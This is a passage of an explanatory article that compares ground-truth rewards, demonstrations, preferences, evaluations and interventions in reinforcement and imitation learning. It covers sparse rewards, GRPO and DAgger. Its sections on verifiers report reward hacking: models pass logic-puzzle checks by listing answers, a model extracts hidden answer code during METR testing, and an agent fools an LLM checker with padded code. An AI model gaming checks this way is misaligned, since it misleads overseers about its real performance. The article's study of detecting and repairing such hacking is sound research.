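# What interactive learning methods need to know: demonstrations, preferences, evaluations, interventions and ground-truth reward compared

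## What can an agent be told about a task, and what must its environment provide?

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are branches of machine learning that train an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot, to act over a series of steps. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In imitation learning, it learns from a teacher who already knows the task, usually a person. Many methods mix the two. A person may watch the agent practise and pick the better of two attempts, score a single attempt, or take the controls when something is about to go wrong. All these methods aim to produce a policy, a rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. They differ in what the agent learns about the task, from whom it learns this, and how much practice it needs to turn that information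 into a policy.

### The decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model whose foundations *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) traces to Richard Bellman's work in 1957. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An episode is a run from start to finish, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions along the way, and it is also called a rollout if the agent produced it by running its current policy.

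Putting a peg into a hole is a standard test of robotic assembly, and it fits the model well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Precision Assembly Tasks*, Inoue, De Magistris and colleagues (2017) used a steel peg only 10 micrometres narrower than its hole, on an arm accurate to within 60 micrometres. Their state was seven numbers: the forces on the peg along three axes, two twisting forces, and two rounded coordinates for the peg's position. They trained one policy to find the hole and another to push the peg in. The searching policy had four actions, each sliding the peg in one direction while pressing down. The inserting policy had five: press straight down, or press while tilting the peg one of four ways. A search could last up to 100 steps and an insertion up to 300.

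The agent received its reward once, at the end of the episode. Success at step k earned 1 − k/H, with H = 300 steps, so an insertion that took 30 steps scored 0.9 and one that took 150 scored 0.5. A failed insertion earned −(Z − z)/Z, where Z is the target depth and z is the depth the peg reached. A peg stuck at the mouth of the hole scored −1, and one that got halfway scored −0.5.

Other designs pay a reward at every step, and the agent then tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory τ:

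R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, when all steps count equally. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) gives an example, a 100-step peg task in which the robot gets 0 for each step with the peg in the hole, −0.5 for each step holding it above the hole, and −1 for any other step. Without discounting, an arm that never finds the hole gets a return of −100. One that wanders for 60 steps, hovers above the hole for 20 and keeps the peg in place for the last 20 gets −70.

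The two teams designed different rewards for the same task, inserting a peg into a hole. Inoue and colleagues rewarded speed and gave partial credit for depth, while the step-by-step design gives partial credit for hovering in the right place. So a reward is a designer's description of the task, and there are other ways to describe it.

### Five signals for one peg

When the peg is a USB plug in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), the reward is 1 if the connection is alive and transmitting, and 0 if not. This is a ground-truth reward: a program or a measurement computes a number that the designers take to define success. Such a measurement isn't always available. Of the three connectors in the paper, only the USB allowed the connection to be detected automatically. *PAKT* (2026) instead applies a trained classifier to the robot's observations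 and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a human operator decides whether the memory module is fully seated in its slot. Measured rewards are therefore hard to separate from human judgments in practice, since somebody has to decide what a classifier should count as success.

In a demonstration, a person performs the task correctly. The operator steers a robot arm by remote control, or holds and guides it, while a computer records the action taken in each state. Video of a person inserting a plug by hand is a weaker form, because it shows the states but not the robot actions that would produce them.

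A person gives a preference by watching two attempts and picking the better one. The choice doesn't show whether either attempt was good. If a peg jams in both attempts, for example, it may be jammed less badly in one than in the other. People can also rank more than two attempts, and they compare pairs of chatbot answers as well as movements.

An evaluation concerns a single piece of behaviour. The person gives an attempt a mark out of ten, or presses a "good" or "bad" button while the arm is moving. The mark can apply to one step, a stretch of the attempt or all of it.

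An intervention happens live, as when an overseer watching a robot arm insert a peg sees that the peg is about to jam and takes over. In *RLIF* (2023), the operator takes control by touching a 3D mouse and hands it back by letting go. The robot receives ten commands a second and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the operator has at most five seconds to spot the problem and act. Such an event can provide two pieces of information. The intervention itself is the decision to step in at that moment, and the correction is the better behaviour that the overseer then supplies. An emergency stop button provides only the intervention.

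People also teach in words. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) treats language as a signal that can cover more than one of the usual categories. For example, "that was better than last time" is a preference, and "tilt it left" is a correction.

### Knowing the task and being able to practise it

All five signals are task information, meaning they bear on which behaviour is wanted. Environment access is separate and covers what the agent can do with its surroundings during training, such as running its policy, starting again, or asking a simulator what would happen next. A method can need little of one and a lot of the other. An engineer with a hundred recorded insertions can apply behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning that predicts the expert's action from the state, and the arm need not move until training is over. Preferences over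 the agent's own attempts require much less work from the teacher, who only has to choose between them, but the arm must produce those attempts. The learner usually also fits a reward model, a function that predicts reward, to the teacher's choices, and then needs many more runs to practise against it.

Methods that use the same kind of task information can also need different access to the environment and the expert. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of learning from the same expert. The learner can study only the recorded demonstrations, which requires neither the environment nor any more of the expert's time. It can run its own policy and compare the resulting trajectories with the expert's, which requires the environment but no further questions to the expert. Or it can run its own policy and ask the expert what she would have done in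 the states it reached, which requires the environment and an expert who is available throughout training.

Access to the environment itself comes in grades. Leaving aside the case where the agent has only a fixed set of old data, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these:

- Online access. The agent submits a policy, runs it from the usual starting point and sees the trajectory.
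- A local simulator. The agent can also return to any state it has already visited and continue from there.
- A generative model, or global simulator. The agent can name any state and action and receive a sample of the next state and the reward.
- Exploratory resets. The agent can start from states drawn from a distribution that somebody has prepared, chosen to cover the situations that matter.

They also define a hybrid that combines the local simulator with exploratory resets.

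With a real arm, online access is the normal case, but after every attempt something must pull the peg out and put it back at the start. The designer also chooses where attempts start. The study that used the step-by-step reward fixed the arm's initial pose to make learning faster, while the peg task in *Q-OIL* (2026) begins from a different, randomly chosen state each time. Going back to the exact moment before a jam, with the same forces on the peg, is close to impossible with real parts but trivial in software. A global simulator is harder to provide. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) explains that in a large problem the agent may not know which states exist or are plausible, so it cannot sensibly name one. Seven numbers picked at random for the forces and position of a peg will often describe a physically impossible state. A simulator also has to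 resemble the real environment. Inoue and colleagues trained on the physical robot partly because a simulation cannot represent every variation in the real environment, and their task needed more precision than the robot itself had.

### Five questions to ask of any method

The table compares the basic form of each signal. It shows who supplies the signal, whether they supply it before or during training, and whether it is about the teacher's behaviour or the agent's. It also shows what the teacher must be able to do (perform the task, judge it, or only notice trouble) and what access to the environment the method needs.

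| Signal | Who supplies it | When | Whose behaviour | Teacher's skill | Environment access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth reward | A sensor or program | Usually during training | The agent's | None during training, but someone must build the measurement | Many runs and resets |
| Demonstration | An expert | Usually before training | The expert's | Performing the task | None for behavioural cloning; runs for some other methods |
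| Preference | Someone who understands the goal | Usually during training | Usually the agent's | Comparing two attempts | Runs, to produce attempts and to practise |
| Evaluation | An observer | During training | The agent's | Judging one attempt | Runs |
| Intervention | An overseer | During training, live | The agent's until the takeover | Noticing trouble, and performing the task if a correction follows | Runs under supervision |

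The teacher can be a program instead of a person. Celemin and colleagues count as teachers the planning programs and controllers that solve the task well but are too slow for everyday use. This matters when reading experiments, because a program can label ten thousand states without getting tired.

A teacher who works during training may answer questions or speak up unprompted. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call these reactive and proactive feedback, and point out that with proactive feedback it is unclear what silence means. An overseer who could have stopped a robot arm but did not may have approved of what it was doing, or she may not have been watching.

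Celemin and colleagues rank the signals by how much skill they demand of the teacher. Corrections that show the right action demand the most, because the teacher must know what to do in that state. Hints such as "a bit further left" demand less, followed by ratings of behaviour as good or bad, and preferences demand the least. Interventions have no fixed place in this order, because a teacher who only presses the stop button needs to recognise a bad situation, while one who then finishes the insertion must also be good at insertions.

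### What "interactive" means, and where the surveys disagree

A signal is interactive if it depends on what the agent currently does. Celemin and colleagues treat this as the defining property, meaning that the learner's policy influences which states end up in the training data. Behavioural cloning from recordings is not interactive, since the recordings would be the same whatever the agent did. Evaluations and interventions are interactive, and so are preferences when the attempts are the agent's own. Demonstrations may or may not be interactive. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it meets a tool it has never used, which is interactive because the robot's difficulty prompted the lesson. Their definition has four conditions: a robot and a human interact, the robot improves as a result, the human influences the robot's behaviour, and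 the robot influences the human's input. A robot that learns alone from a sensor interacts with its environment but has no teacher, so it falls outside this definition.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines its scope more narrowly. It leaves out learning from demonstrations alone and concentrates on methods in which the agent never has to wait for the person and the person need not always be present. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) instead classifies methods by the part of the learning algorithm that the human input changes: the reward, the policy, the exploration or the value function (the agent's estimate of future reward). Under this scheme, pressing a "bad" button changes the reward function if the algorithm subtracts something from the reward, but guides exploration if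 the algorithm removes the action from those it will try.

Corrections are the hardest feedback to classify. Celemin and colleagues class takeovers as corrective demonstrations, closely related to ordinary ones. They note that when a person only nudges the arm off its path, some methods treat the nudge as an implicit preference for the new path over the old. Metz and colleagues group corrections with preferences and rankings as relative feedback, and build on a mathematical model that treats every signal as a choice from a set of options. For Kaufmann and colleagues, a "correction" comes after the attempt is over and an "intervention" comes during it. The timing matters in practice because after a complete attempt the learner can compare the uncorrected version with the improved one, whereas a takeover cuts the attempt short and the learner can only estimate how it would have ended. *Learning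 from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the path the robot had planned in place of the missing part, and treats the human's path as preferred to the planned one.

How we categorize an intervention changes what the agent learns from it. Suppose the peg is about to jam, and the operator takes over, backs it out at an awkward angle, wobbles, and gets it in. A robot that imitates this as a demonstration will learn the awkward angle and the wobble too. If the robot instead treats it as a comparison, it learns only that the operator's actions were better than jamming the peg. The comparison is safer when the operator is improvising, but it discards information when the operator is an expert who has just shown exactly the right move.

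## What does learning from a ground-truth reward require?

A ground-truth reward scores what the agent did but doesn't show what it should have done instead. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) describes two advantages of this. Designers only have to rate solutions, which takes less expertise than producing them, and the agent's skill isn't limited by a teacher's, which is how a program could overtake the best human Go player in 2016. But the agent needs a great deal of practice, and the reward has to measure what its designers want.

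### The loop

Reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. Act. The agent runs its policy and records the trajectory. It has to vary its actions, because it learns only about the ones it tries.
2. Receive reward. A program scores the trajectory, either at every step or once at the end.
3. Estimate which actions raised the reward. The agent compares the result with what it would normally expect from that situation. The difference is the advantage.
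4. Update. The agent makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then starts again with the new policy.

Estimating the advantage is the hard part, since a reward at the end of an episode doesn't show which of the earlier actions earned it. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a simple method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A language model writes a group of answers to the same question, and answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

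Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a maths problem. Four are right and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the right answers more probable. It also limits how far the probabilities can move at once, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

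Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake the model later recovered from gets as much credit as the insight that solved the problem. Training separates the two only over many answers, because the insight appears more often in correct ones. If all 16 answers to a question score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

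### What the loop presupposes

Someone must be able to compute the reward in every state the agent reaches, including states nobody anticipated. Roy observes that designers write a reward with particular scenarios in mind, but the agent will end up in others, where the same reward can be counterproductive. For example, a program might infer how deep a peg is from the height of the gripper, but this works only while the gripper is holding the peg.

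The loop also needs many rollouts. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to twice that late in training.

Each rollout also needs a reset, which is slow for a robot arm but trivial for a language model solving a maths problem. The state is the text so far and each action adds a token, so the model can return to any earlier point by deleting what follows. This gives it what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a local simulator. An agent that edits files or sends emails loses this advantage unless its developers give it a copy of a computer that they can wipe after each attempt.

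Finally, the agent's mistakes must not do serious harm, because it makes many of them early in training. A wrong answer to a maths problem only wastes some electricity, but a wrong movement can break a robot's gripper, and learning drug doses by trial and error on patients would be too dangerous.

### The cost of a sparse reward

A reward is sparse if the agent gets it only on success, and dense if it also gets graded feedback along the way. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with 4 possible actions at each, and exactly one sequence of actions succeeds. An agent choosing at random hits it with probability (1/4)²⁰, so it needs on average

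4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

attempts, or about 1.1 trillion. A robot that takes ten actions a second would spend two seconds on each attempt and about 70,000 years on the whole search, even with instant resets. A simulator that ran a million attempts a second would finish in 13 days. But if the task took 30 steps instead of 20, the same simulator would need over 36,000 years.

Most real tasks are easier because many sequences succeed. If one sequence in a million works, finding one takes a million attempts on average. But the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with trajectory length, as Roy notes, and the share that succeed can shrink just as fast.

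When rewards are sparse, a failed attempt gives the agent little information. In a 20-step task with four possible actions at each step and only one correct sequence, each failure rules out just one of 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences. Adding a reward for getting the first 10 steps right lets the agent search for the first half, keep it, and then search for the second, which takes about 2 × 4¹⁰ attempts, or 2.1 million. With a reward after every correct step, it needs at most 4 tries per step, or 80 in all.

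The designer has supplied the missing information. To place the milestone, she must know what a half-finished solution looks like, so she gives up part of the advantage of only having to rate the result. She can also get it wrong. If an arm earns a point each time the peg arrives above the hole, it can collect points forever by moving the peg away and back. A standard remedy, potential-based shaping, assigns each state a potential Φ(s) and pays a bonus of

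γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Arriving above the hole earns a bonus, and leaving takes it away again. Over an episode the discounted bonuses cancel, and if the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state s₀, so the bonuses speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

A good starting policy also reduces the number of attempts needed to reach a reward. If the agent already picks the right action 80% of the time at each step, it completes all 20 steps with probability 0.8²⁰, or about once in 87 attempts. At 50%, it would need about a million. The starting policy adds information about which actions are plausible in each state, which comes from demonstrations or, for a language model, from the text it has read. Unlike a flawed dense reward, a flawed starting policy doesn't change the definition of success, but it can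 delay learning, or block it if the policy has no chance of trying the winning action.

R1-Zero shows how much the starting policy matters. Its answers were thousands of tokens long and were rewarded only at the end, so a policy that started by producing random text would never have improved. But DeepSeek started from a base model that solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. On a problem with that success rate, 16 attempts include at least one right answer 93% of the time. On a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, all 16 will almost certainly fail, so the advantage will be zero.

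Tasks can also be too easy. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), small language models learned to explain decisions made by rules written as code. When the reward depended only on getting the decision right, it reached its maximum within a few steps and then provided almost no training signal. So a sparse reward is most useful on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and developers have to keep finding such tasks as the agent improves.

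### Where a program can compute the reward

A simulator stores every object's position as a variable, so a few lines of code can check whether a peg is in its hole. Games come with a score or a winner. Unit tests run software on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a maths problem has a known answer, checking a new answer only requires comparing the two. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, which requires a precise statement of what to prove but no known answer.

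All of these depend on people first writing the simulator, the tests, the answer key or the formal statement. After that, checking takes very little effort, and the same work can produce rewards for millions of attempts.

How much a reward guarantees depends on what evidence the grading program requires. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a reward that a model receives for declaring a statement derivable, or a piece of code correct, without any proof and whether or not the declaration is true. It contrasts this with a project in which the model could not earn the reward by bluffing, because it had to produce a counterexample that Lean could verify.

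### Verifiable rewards for language models

Developers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program called the verifier checks each answer and returns the reward. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, published in January 2025, is an unusually pure example because the company applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions.

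DeepSeek's reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code against test cases. The model had to write its maths answers in a set form. To score format, the program checked that the model had put its reasoning between a pair of markers. Neither part graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models here because it had observed that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

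Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and took the most common answer. Both figures exceed the human competitors' average. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check and reconsider its work, although neither was directly rewarded. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at training step 8,200.

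R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages, and nothing in the reward discouraged that. To fix this in the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also used learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety. In the last stage of training, it used the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward it trains on while doing worse at the real objective.

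Since then, developers have taken RLVR well beyond maths and code, and their verifiers have become less purely mechanical. For example, a program can check that an answer has fewer than 100 words, but not that it does what the user asked. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how developers add a learned reward model or a language model to check intent, which takes extra memory and computation. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated environments, also uses a language model for its less exact checks.

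### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Many valuable tasks have no answer key, and it is disputed how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They point to their own project's study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and these judges had already reached their own answers.

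The evaluation organisation METR also finds that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are nonetheless quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

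Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. On a benchmark in which models grade philosophical arguments, they have gained steadily on human experts and would catch up in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. These results are good evidence that progress has not stopped, but weaker evidence about work that nobody knows how to score. Someone had found a way to score both sets of tasks, in the philosophical case by collecting experts' grades beforehand. None of these studies isolates the reward as the cause of the gap between coding exercises and open-ended research, because the two also differ in length and novelty.

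One way to extend checkable rewards is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A rubric for a medical question might give five points for telling the patient to go to hospital and three for asking about other medicines. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted total. Partial credit for mediocre answers makes the reward denser, and experts can put some of their judgment into the reward in advance. But the model can misjudge any criterion.

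*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often models gain unearned credit from an imperfect grader. The study compared graders with the majority vote of a panel of reference models on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. It then trained models against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time. Every 25 rounds of training, it measured the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected. This share was lower with the strong grader but remained noticeable throughout training.

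### When the ground truth is false

A reward computed by a fixed program, like a language model's opinion, can measure something other than what its designers want. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logic puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some going east and some west, and must find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual verifier applies the model's rule to the same trains and checks that it gives every train the right direction. A model can therefore pass by listing the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west").

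To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same output again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, took the shortcut regularly, and models trained without it, including GPT-4o, never did. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. All the models together took it 40 times on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 times on the harder half. Some outputs contained the list in a form that looked like a rule.

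GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing them can't show what caused the shortcuts. To test the cause, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model identically except that one verifier checked the original names and the other checked the changed ones. With the original names, a gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the changed names it stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but within it the choice of verifier clearly caused the gap.

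The same problem affects tests of finished models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that its measure of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating.

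The effect of a verifier's errors depends heavily on whether they are random or systematic. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts in the research. In one, RLVR tolerates verifier noise of up to 20%; in the other, it amplifies hacking that starts small. A short calculation shows how both can be true. If a verifier randomly reverses 20% of its verdicts, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so learning slows down but still goes in the right direction. If the verifier instead always accepts one particular trick, the trick gets a reward of 1, while honest attempts that succeed half the time average 0.5, so training favours the trick. The trick's lead is bigger on harder tasks, which would explain why the train shortcuts clustered in the hard puzzles.

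### Can designers repair the reward?

Designers can often treat exploits as bugs and fix them as they appear. Changing the names removed the incentive to list trains. In the reinforcement learning experiments with the *Gaia2* verifier, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which caused the language model checking them to accept them by mistake. The developers added a check on style, and the hacking stopped. Designers can also look for bugs before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes running many test inputs through the verifier to find bugs such as accepting a program because of what it prints instead of what it computes.

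But someone has to notice the exploit first, and the reward doesn't help with that, because a wrongly accepted answer scores the same as a right one. The reward can rise whether the model is learning the task or the exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting such errors, and can leave it impossible to determine which answers were correct.

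The missing information has to come from outside. One option is to use other verifiers that the policy never trains against. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring the robot's attempts at each stage of training with both the training verifier and a panel of others, and watching for a gap between their scores. This fails if the whole panel shares the same blind spot. Another option is to plant loopholes, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does in tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A program can then flag every use of a planted loophole with certainty, but it can't do this for other loopholes.

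The most direct option is to have a reliable judge audit a sample of the answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives conditions under which these audits can correct the training to reduce hacking and increase correctness. Its method did both in contextual bandits, which are simple problems with one decision per episode.

The case for repairing a reward is therefore strongest when designers can say exactly what they want and the only problem is that the verifier didn't enforce it, as with the trains. The case is weaker for rubrics, where even the better grader kept giving credit that the panel rejected. In both cases, designers need a better source of truth than the reward they are repairing, and for open-ended work that usually means asking people.

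## What can be learned from demonstrations, and must the expert stay available?

An agent searching for a single correct 20-step sequence may need a trillion attempts, while one demonstration gives it the sequence. But a demonstration covers only the states the expert visited, and an agent that makes a mistake soon reaches others. It can then guess, ask the expert, or practise in the environment. Researchers have argued since at least 2010 about how much it helps to keep the expert available, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the expert, the agent and the task.

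### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, without any runs or further help from the expert. The simplest loss is the share of recorded states in which the policy picks a different action. A more common choice is the log loss,

L(π) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action aₜ in state sₜ, and the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. A step where the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, and one where it gives 0.01 adds 4.6. Language models learn from text with the same loss, with each token as an action.

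### How errors compound

Training measures the loss in the expert's states, but the agent has to act in its own. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability e at each step while it is still on the expert's path. After its first mistake it is lost, and it pays a cost of 1 at that step and every later one. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs H − t + 1, so the expected loss is

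Σ e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹(H − t + 1), summed from t = 1 to H.

Each of the H terms is at most eH, so the total is at most eH². Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues use this argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) to explain why the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

With e = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 100. This is already the maximum total cost when each step costs between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The sum is about 37, whereas an agent that recovered immediately from each mistake would lose only about 1. The sum also grows faster than the horizon. With e = 0.001, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps raises the sum from 4.9 to 18.8.

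Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general version, in which e is the average error in the expert's states, and note that the loss does grow this fast on some problems. They also show the effect in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, an agent learned to steer from a person's laps on a track that the kart could fall off. More laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The agent trained to imitate it often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the expert had never been.

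### DAgger: the expert labels the agent's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent clones the recording.
2. The agent runs its policy, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken there.
3. The agent adds these labels to all its earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
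4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

When Mario gets stuck against an obstacle during training, the expert labels jumping as the correct action, and the next policy can learn from that example.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the agent acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the episode. Moving the handover one step later adds nothing if the agent picks the expert's action at that step, and at most u if it doesn't. Moving it from the start of the episode to the end takes H such changes, so the agent's total loss is at most

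u × e × H

where e is now the error rate in the agent's own states. With e = 0.01, H = 100 and u = 2, that is 2 instead of 100. DAgger itself comes within a small constant of this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH.

Recoverability means that u is small. Sliding a peg slightly the wrong way takes a step or two to correct, so u is small. Dropping it out of reach wastes the rest of the episode, so u is close to H and the bound is back to eH². The error rate e can also be higher than in cloning, since the policy has to be right in a wider variety of states.

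In the kart experiment, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The agent almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never after 15. In Mario, where the stages were about 4,250 units long, DAgger's agent travelled about 3,000 units on average. It did slightly better when the expert also took some of the actions in the early rounds, possibly because an agent acting alone produced so many images of Mario stuck in the same place.

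DAgger requires much more than behavioral cloning. Twenty rounds of kart racing take about 20,000 labels, and the expert must supply them for situations she would never have got into. The agent must also be free to make mistakes, which is safe in a game but not on a road. In some variants, the expert decides when to take over, which limits the danger.

### What any method can achieve

The bound for cloning leaves open whether a cleverer method could do better with the same recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues answered this for environments with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the right action in a state may differ from one step to the next. For any method that learns from N demonstrations, there is an environment in which it loses at least the order of

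|S|H²/N

compared with the expert. Cloning a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same situation, achieves this rate, so no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

The reason is that some states don't appear in any demonstration. At each step, the agent has a chance of up to about |S|/N of reaching such a state and having to guess. By step t it has guessed wrong with probability about |S|t/N, and adding this up over H steps gives |S|H²/N.

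The same limit applies if the agent can run its own policy for N episodes and query the expert throughout, as in DAgger. This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because in the worst-case environment the agent can't recover from a mistake, even if the expert then tells it what she would have done.

Knowing the dynamics does help. A learner that knows how a car responds to the steering wheel can plan its way back to the road even if no demonstration shows how. Rajaraman and colleagues' method copies the expert in states where it has seen her act. Elsewhere, it uses the dynamics to choose actions that keep its distribution of states close to hers. For a deterministic expert, this lowers the loss to the order of |S|H^1.5/N. With 10 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constant factors, the loss falls from 10 to 1. A follow-up paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error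 Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), proves that no method can improve on the exponent of 1.5 in general.

They also compared demonstrations with rewards. In the same example with four possible actions, an agent needs about 10,000 demonstrations to get within 10 points of the target, or about 400,000 episodes of practice with a reward. They conclude that a good teacher is much more useful than step-by-step rewards. But the two targets differ, because the imitator tries to match its expert and the reinforcement learner tries to match the best possible policy.

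### When cloning doesn't depend on the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the log loss can avoid the problem. They count mistakes per trajectory instead of per step. The agent and a deterministic expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so an episode is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is acting. It therefore doesn't matter that the agent trained on the expert's states.

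If the return always lies between 0 and R, an episode with a disagreement costs at most R, however long it is. Minimising the log loss makes disagreement less likely as the number of demonstrations grows. With probability 1 − δ, the agent's loss is at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / N

where |Π| is the number of policies it is choosing from. For example, an agent choosing from a million policies needs about 1,400 demonstrations to be 95% sure of losing no more than a tenth of R. This is true whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

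The loss can still depend on the horizon through R or |Π|. If the agent can earn a point at every step, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with H too, and the loss is again proportional to H². Rajaraman and colleagues analysed this case, in which the agent learns nothing about how to act in a state at step 7 from seeing the expert's action in the same state at step 6. A neural network normally uses the same weights at every step, so it can apply what it learns at one step to another.

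| What the analysis assumes | Access during training | How the loss grows with H |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed error rate in the expert's states | None | H² |
| A fixed error rate in the agent's states, and cheap recovery | Runs, and an expert on call | H |
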